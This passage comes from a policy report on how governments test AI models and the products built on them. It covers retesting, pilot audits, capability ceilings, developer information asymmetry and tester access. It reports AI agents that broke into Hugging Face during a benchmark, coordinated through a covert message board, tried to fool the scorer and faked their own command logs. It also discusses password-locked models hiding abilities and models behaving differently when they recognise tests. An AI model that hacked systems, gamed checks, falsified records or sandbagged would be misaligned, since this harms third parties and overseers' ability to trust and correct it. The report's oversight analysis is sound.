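These triggers were meant for the most advanced systems, and the first is barely relevant to a shop. The other two fit the refund agent well. IMDA adds two more triggers, scheduled reviews and user complaints. A small part of the original test is enough for a scheduled review, while complaints may require new test cases. After a major change, IMDA recommends repeating the same tests so the company can see whether the system has become less safe.

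Retesting need not always be exhaustive. UK AISI was piloting a process that starts with an automated test taking a few days. If that test turns up something worrying, one or two weeks of partly manual work follow, and if the concern remains, experts spend several weeks attacking the system. Between tests, the shop can monitor the live agent and should bring in a human at once if daily refunds suddenly double. A government tester is in a harder position because it may not hear that the product has changed.

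### What governments have done so far

Between August 2023 and May 2024 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited developers and providers of AI recruitment tools. Inside Privacy's *ICO Audit on AI Recruitment Tools* notes that the audits were voluntary and left out generative AI and tools that process biometric data. The audits predate the kind of agent in the example above, but they show what inspecting particular products can find. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that some tools guessed applicants' gender and ethnicity from their names, and that some let recruiters filter out people with protected characteristics. Such a filter, like the flaws in OpenAI's agent, exists only in the finished product.

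The ICO made 296 recommendations and 42 advisory notes, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Audit of AI Recruitment Tools*, and its criticisms included a lack of accuracy testing. The companies accepted all the recommendations at least in part. The ICO (2024) also published a list of questions for organisations to ask before buying AI recruitment tools. However, the companies may not have carried out the recommendations they accepted, and companies with worse tools may have declined to take part.

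Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which ran from February to May 2025, was closer to the procedure described above. It paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The applications included summarising medical reports for a hospital and drafting emails to a bank's wealthy clients. Most testers used a few hundred test cases, and many pairs needed 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks. Thirteen of the 17 had trouble finding or generating suitable test data.

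At Changi General Hospital, the testers checked the facts the model extracted from reports as well as its final recommendation on how to monitor a patient. They compared the extracted facts with a doctor's version, then ran them through the decision tree in the medical guidelines to see what the recommendation should have been. This let them trace a wrong recommendation to a misread report or a misapplied guideline.

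IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation wanted to learn how to test, and they did not ask to see any of the test results, which probably made companies more willing to take part. But the pilot does not show how many of the 17 applications were safe. It used system-specific tests for a generic purpose, and its lessons went into IMDA's guidelines.

According to the OECD, a permanent scheme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, followed on 7 July 2025. Techgoondu's *Singapore expands AI assurance pilot to test AI agents, prompt injections* (2025) reported that the sandbox would also cover agents, data leaks and prompt injection. The sandbox's case studies now include customer service, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026).

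The Singapore and Korea joint test of June 2026 produced the most detailed public numbers. Each institute ran the 12 tasks ten times with each of three agents, built on large models that the report does not name, for a total of 360 runs. None of the runs included an attacker. The table gives the share of completed runs in which the agent met every criterion for both correctness and safety.

| Model behind the agent | Singapore's six tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's six tasks, run by Korea | Korea's six tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's six tasks, run by Korea |
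|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Most failed runs missed only a few criteria, and the agents met at least 74% of the correctness criteria in every column. But agents that did the job well did not always handle data safely. In one task, a pushy customer asked about a late laptop and demanded the supplier's name and prices. In Singapore's runs of this task, the agents on models A and C met every correctness criterion but broke at least one safety rule in every run.

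The two institutes used the same tasks, models and marking model, but each built its own test environment. Both ranked the three models in the same order on each set of tasks, but their scores could differ widely. On Singapore's tasks, model B scored 58.3% when Singapore ran them and 35.0% when Korea did. Its safety scores were almost identical in both runs, so the gap came from how often it completed the tasks correctly. If a regulator had set the pass mark at 50%, model B would have passed in Singapore and failed in Korea. According to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, participants in the 2025 pilot had already asked for standards that would give two testers of the same system the same result.

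## What a model's test result shows about a product built on it

Companies build far more products than any government can inspect, but many run on the same few models. Testers could save a lot of work if a model's test results applied to every product built on it. Some results do carry over, but others add nothing to what a tester knows about a particular product.

### The highest score any system could reach

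A model can't take a test by itself. Somebody has to write an instruction and choose how the model's predictions turn into text, and they often add tools as well. Every score therefore belongs to a system, even if testers publish it under the model's name. Write *m* for the model, *S*(*m*) for the set of all systems that people could build on it, and φ(*s*) for the test score of one such system, *s*. The model's *ceiling* is the best score in the whole set:

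C(*m*) = max φ(*s*), taken over every *s* in *S*(*m*)

Testers can't try every system that could be built on a model, so they try some and keep the best score. Leaving aside luck and leaked answers, that score can't exceed the highest score any such system could reach. The more effort testers put into elicitation, the closer they should get to it. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's abilities but never an upper one.

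Testers also have to decide which systems built on the model to include. A maths test usually leaves out systems with calculators, because it aims to measure the model itself. A test of what attackers could do should include any tool they could realistically get. If they could obtain the model's *weights* (the numbers that make up the trained network), it should also include versions they could train further.

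### From "the model cannot" to "the product cannot"

Suppose a government tests cyberattack skills and has decided that a system scoring below a threshold τ is too weak to help attackers much. If the model's ceiling C(*m*) is below τ, then φ(*s*) is below τ for every product *s* built on the model, because C(*m*) is the maximum of those scores. That one result would clear the shop's refund agent, a coding assistant and products that nobody has thought of yet, whatever filters they have.

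Safety engineers know this as an *inability argument*. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, work one out for cyberattacks and call it the simplest and best understood argument that a system will not behave in a certain way. The logic is sound, but it needs three premises:

- The testers' best score is close to the ceiling.
- A system that fails the test tasks would also fail to cause the real harm.
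- The ceiling stays where it is for as long as people use the product.

To connect test tasks with real harm, Goemans and colleagues start from the easiest attacks, such as a non-expert looking for flaws in the software of critical infrastructure. A model that can't help with these probably can't help with anything harder. They doubt that anyone can list unfamiliar kinds of attack in advance, so they want developers to watch for them after release and revise the argument if one appears. *Safety Cases* (2024) describes a more demanding version of the argument, in which the model still fails at the dangerous tasks after testers train it specifically to do them.

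### How a "cannot" comes undone

Testers' most common mistake is misjudging the limit of what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart cite GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the flaws in a test of buffer overflows, a common type of software bug. Another team, Project Naptime, then gave the model a better *scaffold*, the instructions, tools and program that surround a model when it works on a task. The model exploited 71% of the flaws on its first attempt and all of them when allowed repeated attempts. A regulator that cleared models scoring below 50% would have cleared this one after the first test.

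Small computing budgets can produce the same mistake. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave six models from two companies between five and 30 million tokens per attempt, which is ten to a thousand times the usual allowance. They also reused AISI's results on two sets of cyber tasks. Larger budgets raised scores substantially in cybersecurity, on hard mathematics and on command-line tasks. Newer models scored higher and solved harder tasks at large budgets, so a fixed small budget may understate each new generation's abilities by more than the last. In the cyber runs, the models received feedback on whether each answer was correct, as real attackers often do, because they can see whether a break-in worked.

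The choice of scaffold matters as well. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 questions that require web searches, file reading and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy varied by 28 percentage points depending on the scaffold. This gap excludes runs affected by a software fault, and it falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. The simplest scaffold also had slightly different tools, which may explain part of the gap. The results did not support Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffolds.

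A model could also hide an ability. Researchers can train a model to answer well only when it sees a password, and a tester without the password will underrate it. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) gives a formal argument that some hidden abilities can't be exposed by testing an unchanged model's behaviour, so testers have to alter the model to find them. Adding random noise to password-locked models raised their scores without the password, and further training can also recover hidden abilities. There is much less evidence that noise helps with a model nobody has locked. That evidence comes from one model, Mistral Large, and includes two runs on 30 maths problems.

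A finding that a model cannot do something means that the testers, with their skill, money and tools, could not get the model to do it. This is good evidence about what amateurs could do with the model, but weaker evidence about hostile governments, which may have better experts and more computing power. The evidence also weakens over time, because somebody may build a better scaffold next year.

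### From "this product is safe" to "the model is safe"

Even with a perfect test, one product's low score does not set an upper limit on how high the underlying model can score, because another product built on the same model may score much higher.

Anthropic sold such a pair of products in June 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Anthropic put classifiers, separate AI systems that look for potential misuse, in front of Fable 5. When a request concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, the classifiers usually pass it to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's tests with the classifiers set to block requests outright, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards on Mythos 5, provided it to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, and said it had the strongest cybersecurity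 abilities of any model. Tests of Fable 5 alone would have missed the underlying model's offensive cyber abilities.

Mythos 5's score doesn't show how well Fable 5's safeguards work either. Those tests of Fable 5 did not include attempts to get around the classifiers, so only attacks on the finished product can show how well it holds up. Anthropic's outside bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours, though UK AISI made progress towards one in a short initial test.

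A company can still argue that a capable model is safe when used through its product, but the argument needs extra premises. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example in which the system can cause serious harm but restrictions stop it, nobody will modify it to remove them, and nobody will steal the weights. The last two premises concern the company's conduct and security, which no test of the product can check.

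### A worked example

Suppose a regulator has a set of 100 cyberattack tasks and worries about any system that solves half of them. It tests three models with their safeguards off. Because later tools may raise the scores, it adds a margin of 30 points, slightly more than the largest gap Starace measured. The scores in this example are invented.

| Model | Best score in testing | Score plus margin | What the regulator can conclude |
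|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | 45% | Products built on A will probably stay below 50% for now |
| B | 35% | 65% | B is below the threshold, but better tools could take it over |
| C | 80% | Already over 50% | Some systems built on C are dangerous, so the safeguards of each product matter |

Suppose a bank builds a chatbot on model C with a strict filter, and it solves 2% of the tasks. A travel company builds one on model A with no filter, and it solves 10%. If an attacker gets past the bank's filter, its chatbot's score could rise to about 80%, while nothing the attacker says to the travel chatbot is likely to get it much past 15%. Yet the bank's chatbot looks safer by product scores alone. A high ceiling for the underlying model shows how much damage a broken filter could do, though it doesn't show whether the filter works.

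GPT-4 Turbo gained 66 points at the first attempt with a better scaffold, so a margin of 30 points would not have been enough. Such margins make sense only after testers have put serious effort into elicitation.

### One model, two interfaces

Evaluators usually reach a model through its API, the interface that other programs use, whereas most people use a chat window. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues compared the two for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (August 2026). They put 401 multiple-choice questions to the model through the API and through ChatGPT without logging in, each with web search on and off. The questions came from BBQ, a benchmark on social bias, and SafetyBench, a broader safety benchmark. The researchers asked each question three times under each of the four conditions and collected 4,812 answers within a week. The table shows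 the share of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Interface | Search off | Search on | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ | API | 81.9% | 77.8% | −4.1 |
| BBQ | ChatGPT | 79.1% | 75.9% | −3.2 |
| SafetyBench | API | 88.5% | 80.6% | −7.9 |
| SafetyBench | ChatGPT | 85.9% | 84.4% | −1.5 |

Search made the answers less accurate in all four rows. On SafetyBench, the API did better than ChatGPT without search but worse with it. A tester who used only the API would have concluded that search lowers the SafetyBench score by about eight points, but in ChatGPT the score fell by less than two.

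Up to 21% of questions got inconsistent answers across the three attempts within a single condition, so chance explains much of the variation. Even so, answers differed more often between the two interfaces than across attempts on the same interface. When the model used search, only 4% of the web pages cited in the answers to a question appeared through both interfaces.

The study covers one model family and two public benchmarks, whose questions the model may have seen in training. Encarnación and colleagues also worry about refusals, because the model often answered a question on another try after declining it once. But there were only six refusals, from four questions about stereotypes, which is very little evidence about how ChatGPT handles dangerous requests. The API was a fair guide to ChatGPT's accuracy, within four points in every condition, but a poor guide to the effect of search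 and the sources users see.

The interface can matter much more in products that change the model's task. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, describe two medical assistants built on the same model. One answers a question about a drug interaction directly, while the other must first ask about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. A test of the model gives the same result for both. They write a product's behaviour as *B* = *f*(*M*, *S*, *C*), where *M* is the model, *S* is the scaffold and *C* is the setting in which people use it. *M* alone determines *B* only if *S* and *C* don't vary.

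Researchers tested four scaffolds on three models. An instruction to help users check the answers raised one model to the top score on that measure but had no measurable effect on another. A safeguard that works on one model may therefore not work on a different one.

Other evidence suggests that scaffolds matter less for ordinary safety questions. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) covers six leading models in four configurations. According to Starace's summary, the scaffold had little effect on measured safety when the question format stayed the same. The experiment did not include chemical, biological or cyber risks.

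### Is safety a property of models?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that, with a few exceptions, safety questions can't be settled by looking at the model alone. Their main example is a phishing email, which asks someone to click a link and may otherwise look like any other email. The danger is on the linked web page, which isn't in the model's input, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Similarly, most of what a bioterrorist would ask is ordinary biology. They want most defences placed where attacks arrive, such as in email scanners. They also want red-teaming to give early warning of what attackers can do with the best models, which is close to what this report calls generic testing.

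Their argument is mainly about misuse, and they accept that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful however they are used. Fable 5 supports their point about the downsides of refusals, because Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry questions, including harmless ones, to a weaker model to block a few dangerous requests. But their claim that information on making pathogens is readily available online looks weaker now, since AISI has found that AI helps non-experts write virus-recovery instructions much better than the internet alone does.

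Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Benchmarks* that when a language model is tested before release, a good score on one set of questions guarantees nothing about the next set. A car that survives a crash at 100 km/h should survive one at 60, because engineers understand the physics, but nobody has a comparable theory of language models. The researchers took 160 dangerous requests, worded the instructions around each in 20 ways, for example by changing the capitalisation, and gave them to 11 models. For most of the models, the safety score varied by at least five percentage points between wordings, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, it varied by as much as 20.

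They conclude that regulators should stop relying on benchmarks, require human oversight of high-risk uses and require warnings on the rest. The experiment supports a more modest conclusion, because it tested openly downloadable models without the filters a product would have, and it measured refusal, which is easier to disrupt than capability. Testers can also account for the effect of wording by trying many versions and reporting the worst result. Even so, no pre-release test can guarantee how a product will behave, and regulators should not claim that one does.

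### Hazards that belong to the model

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the product or its use, and that blanket statements for or against either are unhelpful. The formula helps explain when each side is right. An attacker can achieve the highest score among the systems they can reach. For a product on the company's own servers, those systems are the product as sold plus whatever clever requests can get out of it. Safeguards determine the size of that set, so testers have to examine the product.

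If a company publishes the weights, or someone steals them, an attacker can reach every system in *S*(*m*), so the product's filters no longer matter and the ceiling is the right measure of risk. Goemans and colleagues point out that a developer can't effectively withdraw an open model, because people can copy it and pass it on. The case for its safety therefore has to account for tools that don't exist yet. Barnett and Thiergart reported in 2024 that experts thought determined states could already steal the weights of leading models.

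Testing the eventual product would also come too late to prevent harm from a model's internal use. A developer's staff may work with a model for months before customers see any product, perhaps without the safeguards that customers will get. Barnett and Thiergart worry that a powerful model with harmful aims could cause a catastrophe during training or internal use. Such a model might also use abilities that human testers had failed to draw out, so even a careful estimate of what it can do at most could be too low.

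*Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) distinguishes "upstream" from "downstream" safety. Traditional engineers work downstream. For example, they assess a self-driving car on the roads and in the weather it will meet. Upstream work assesses whether a model could escape human control or explain how to make bombs, regardless of the product it is used in.

### Models without a defined task

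*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why the ordinary way of evaluating AI breaks down for general-purpose models. Developers train a traditional system for one job, such as predicting which borrowers will repay a loan. To test it, they hold back some past cases with known outcomes and count how many it gets right. The test has a clear target, a limited range of inputs and a result that another evaluator can reproduce.

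A general-purpose model learns to predict missing words, and nobody wants a regulator to certify it for that. Testers measure broad abilities such as reasoning instead. Wang and colleagues consider the link between those abilities and performance on real tasks quite tenuous, partly because companies go on to adapt the same model in very different ways. They would rather regulate uses, and accept rules based on a model's technical properties only when three conditions hold:

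- Rules about uses would be impractical.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology itself.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

This is a strong objection to any certificate declaring a general-purpose model "safe" or "accurate". It is weaker against ceiling tests, because a risk model specifies the task even though training did not. A tester can ask whether a model helps a novice make a particular class of chemical without deciding what the model is for. Rules about uses are also hard to enforce against someone making a weapon in secret.

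Building a product on a model also gives it a specific task. The refund agent must pay customers who are owed refunds and refuse the others, so testers can write cases and set pass marks for it even though the underlying model has no defined purpose. But a defined task does not guarantee reproducible results, as Singapore and South Korea found in their joint test.

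## What developers know that government testers do not

Government testers usually examine a model or product for a few days or weeks, at a time the developer has agreed to. The developer has watched it since training began and knows what went into it, how people use it and what the company is withholding. Economists call this imbalance *information asymmetry*. In generic testing, it mainly causes governments to lose sight of the newest models. In system-specific testing, it means nobody outside the company can be sure that the tested version is the one in use.

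### What generic testers miss

Testers can only include models they can access when they plot a trend. Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026 and kept them inside the company, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. From public models alone, one can argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace, as the blogger thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Including the internal models raises the estimate of Anthropic's rate of progress from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times its earlier rate. Scores from later internal models would also have helped AISI decide whether Claude Mythos Preview's jump in cyber skills was a one-off.

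Most outside evaluators have to work with public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) evaluated such models on skills that matter in AI research and found that these skills were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

Only the developer can search a model's training data for a benchmark's questions, so when scores jump, government testers can't easily tell whether the model has improved or memorised the answers. This is less of a problem for system-specific tests, because a product that pays the wrong customer has failed regardless of what its model was trained on. Training data becomes important again when someone has to explain why a product misbehaved.

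A developer may have spent months on elicitation, learning how to get the best performance out of its model. If government testers with less time and simpler tools conclude that the model lacks a dangerous capability, the developer may know from its own results that they are wrong. This gap in knowledge mostly weakens model-level tests.

Developers often publish summaries of their internal results, which outsiders can't check. When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, it found that the report's argument relied substantially on non-public evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal tests of AI research skills, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a staff survey. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but a government tester without such a relationship would have had only the summary.

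### What product testers miss

When a chatbot refuses a question about pathogens, the cause could be the model's training, an instruction that customers never see, or a separate filter. The cause doesn't matter for judging the current product, but it helps predict how the product will behave in future, because a company can remove an instruction or a filter much more quickly than it can retrain a model. Hidden filters also distort generic tests, since a benchmark run through a filtered product partly measures the filter.

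Without the developer's logs of real conversations, testers have to guess what customers ask and may test the wrong cases. Logs also show which attacks have already worked. They could help generic research too, since an uplift study measures how much AI helps volunteers in an experiment, whereas logs would show how often real people try to misuse it and how far they get.

Tests of a product go out of date when the company changes it, and the company may do so without announcing the update or changing the product's name. As a result, two institutes that run the same benchmark a month apart can test different models without knowing it.

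Users and journalists sometimes notice when a public product changes. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that nobody outside a company can notice changes to the systems it uses internally. These systems may also change faster, because no customers need a stable version.

Kwon and Casper describe how companies use "helpful-only" versions of their models, which comply with any request, for internal research. Internal systems may also be able to change the company's code or start training runs. Regulators can't reliably find out which of these systems exist, so system-specific testers have no product to examine. Generic testing also suffers, because a risk model that starts with a malicious customer leaves out harm that begins inside the company.

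In July 2026, agents in an internal OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was a research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A pre-release testing scheme would not have covered it.

Companies can give outside testers access to their internal models if they choose. In a pilot for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning. The pilot covered one month.

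### Honest gaps and strategic ones

Sometimes the developer doesn't know about a problem either. OpenAI learned of the Hugging Face breach a week after it happened, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). If a government had asked during that week whether anything was wrong, OpenAI would have answered honestly but incorrectly.

Other gaps serve the developer's interests. A company can offer testers its second-best model, or give them access only a few days before launch, when a bad result would be hard to act on. It can also optimise for a test it expects, without necessarily breaking any rule.

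A developer can also supply a different version from the one it releases. In April 2025 Meta launched Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a high rank on LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better one. The small print of Meta's announcement disclosed that an experimental version tuned for conversation had earned the rank. That version came second, while the version that people could download came 32nd when LMArena later listed it. LMArena complained that Meta's reading of its rules was not what it expected from developers. LMArena is a commercial leaderboard, but a government that tests whatever version a developer sends is open to the same problem.

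Testers who suspect that a developer has given them a model that differs from the public version can put the same questions to both. Answers vary between attempts, so testers need to compare results over hundreds of questions. This check doesn't work when the versions are meant to differ. When developers give CAISSI models with reduced safeguards, it has to verify or trust that nothing else has changed.

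Developers could also tamper with the answers, for example by reporting the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor chose, as Goyal, Cen and Ho describe in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). How well auditors can detect this depends partly on their access to the model.

If a product behaves differently a week after its test, testers may be unable to tell whether the developer made a routine update or deliberately supplied a different version for testing. They can at least ask the developer to state in writing which version it supplied, so that a false statement would be a clear breach and not a misunderstanding.

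### When the model recognises the test

Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and may then behave differently. In generic testing, this makes generations of models hard to compare, because part of any trend in scores may come from newer models noticing tests more often. A model that held back on dangerous tasks when it suspected a test would also look less capable than it is.

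In system-specific testing, a clean result may only show how the product behaves when its inputs look like a test. In that case the 3/*n* rule fails because the trials do not resemble real use, and even a thousand clean trials are little evidence of how the product will behave with the next customer.

METR raised this concern about Anthropic's own assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, according to PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis*. Developers are better placed than outsiders to investigate it because they can read the model's reasoning and compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour with customers.

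### The inquiry into the Hugging Face breach

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into software and bring back data as proof. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), agents with impossible tasks often looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but the agents turned a shared software store into a message board. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

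OpenAI let in three outside researchers, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit. On 29 July they agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and was the company already using them internally?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason, and how did their reasoning change?
5. Did they try to hide what they were doing?
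6. Did they work together, and how?
7. Did the design of the benchmark contribute?

OpenAI asked for the last question. Everything else was out of scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern.

The researchers were due to spend two days on OpenAI's premises. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. After they pointed out what was missing, OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in total. On the last visit it gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents that had used the message board, some of which they already had, bringing the total to about 1,300. Had the inquiry ended on schedule, it would have relied on about a fifth of these.

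To check whether the larger set was complete, the researchers also picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their set wrote well over 95% of the relevant messages. Parts of many transcripts were still missing, and more than 7% contained places where agents had faked the record of their own commands. The researchers found only small, obvious fakes, but could not rule out more convincing ones.

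Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of words, too much for anyone to read in six days, so the researchers gave most of the reading to agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the team did not catch for some time. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called the AI analysis "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning, according to The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. OpenAI's filters also hindered the work until the company supplied a version of Sol without them.

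The researchers could not question the prototype that had done most of the hacking. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers could not use it either. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had argued in July that investigators should be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The researchers could run only the model that had played a smaller part in the hacking, and training was out of scope.

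OpenAI could also redact anything non-public. The researchers' private report to the company contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public report, so the researchers paraphrased others. METR says that, except where its report notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions. METR also acknowledges worrying that a damaging report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in, and says this affected its judgement calls in drafting and in negotiating redactions. It stands by its findings, but a government inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

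The inquiry was strong within its scope. The researchers saw raw transcripts, spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers and took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits. But the scope was too narrow. Greg Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, wrote to OpenAI on 2 September that the agents had first got past its internet restrictions on 26 May. He also wrote that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, and that the company had let the tests continue. The agreed period began on 26 June, but nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later, so the researchers could say little about those warnings.

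Casar also complained that OpenAI had not released the logs. In its reply, OpenAI did not name any law enforcement or other government agency with which it had shared information about the incident. Goyal and colleagues point out that California's incident-reporting law did not require a report.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR had much more time at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines whether AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October, took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about 15 interviews. Anthropic supplied figures on training and computing power, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for future ones.

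METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. It thought AI probably accounted for most of the current speed-up, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025.

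The estimate depends on some debatable choices: other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports METR's suggestion that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing how each company trained its models. METR's overall judgement, which not all its staff shared, was that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it.

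METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. For the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

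The missing evidence matters most for the forecast. METR saw no significant bottleneck, whether in ideas, data or computing power, that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. Its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it learned more. According to thezvi, Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, so readers can't tell whether METR's final view was better founded than its earlier ones. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might have read it differently.

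METR's access revealed something that readers of Anthropic's public documents could not have known. In August, Anthropic had published a risk report stating that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, so the public statement was not false, but most readers would not have taken it to mean a figure as close to two as 1.97.

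METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. However, it considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

OpenAI limited what its investigators could examine, and Anthropic limited what METR could publish. Limits on publication are less of a problem for a government, provided that its own staff can read the full version, because officials can act on unpublished evidence but not on evidence that nobody was allowed to collect.

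### Why developers withhold information

Trade secrets are the most common reason developers withhold information. A company's training methods are a large part of what it sells, and they lose their value if rivals learn them. OpenAI cited intellectual property when it limited quotations from its agents' reasoning.

After METR's assessment, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish gave a further reason for the redactions. He wrote that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This would worsen the risks that METR was worried about. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. His argument is reasonable, but outsiders can't tell how much of the secrecy it explains,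 because a company that cared only about profit would have redacted the same pages.

Privacy concerns apply mainly to usage logs, which contain people's medical questions, work documents and personal troubles, though training data can also include personal information. These concerns are a good reason not to hand over raw logs, but a weaker reason to keep testers from seeing counts, samples with the names removed, or the results of searches that the company runs for them.

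Access to a model can itself create security risks. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use even ordinary access to extract a model's training data, train a copy on its answers or find jailbreaks. With more access, they could steal more, including the model's weights. Logs can also reveal sensitive information about other companies. METR left some search terms out of its Hugging Face report because they named outside services that nobody had yet publicly linked to the incident.

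These reasons justify withholding information from the public much better than withholding it from a government. A few officials who read a training summary in a secure room are unlikely to help a rival. Governments do leak, though, and some have AI companies of their own to favour. A developer may also fear that what it shows a testing institute will reach a regulator that can fine it, though it is unlikely to give this as a reason for withholding information.

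## How much access testers need

Testers who know less than the developer usually ask for more access, and developers usually want to give less. It therefore matters how much more a test can find with each additional kind of access, and researchers have only recently begun to measure this.

### The ladder of access

A language model writes by giving each possible next word a probability and then choosing one, so a developer can show testers the probabilities as well as the text. The developer can also show them the *activations*, the numbers that the model's layers compute, or let them *fine-tune* the model (train it further on their own examples). The table gives one test that each kind of access makes possible.

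| What testers get | A test it makes possible |
|---|---|
| Outputs only | Asking a benchmark's questions and marking the answers |
| Output probabilities | Checking cheaply whether a company has changed its model |
| Internal activations | Looking for signs inside the model that it is lying |
| Weights or fine-tuning | Training the model briefly to bring out an ability it hides |
| Documents and data | Searching the training data for a benchmark's questions |
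| Logs | Finding out which attacks real users have tried |
| Staff | Asking engineers how they responded to a security warning |

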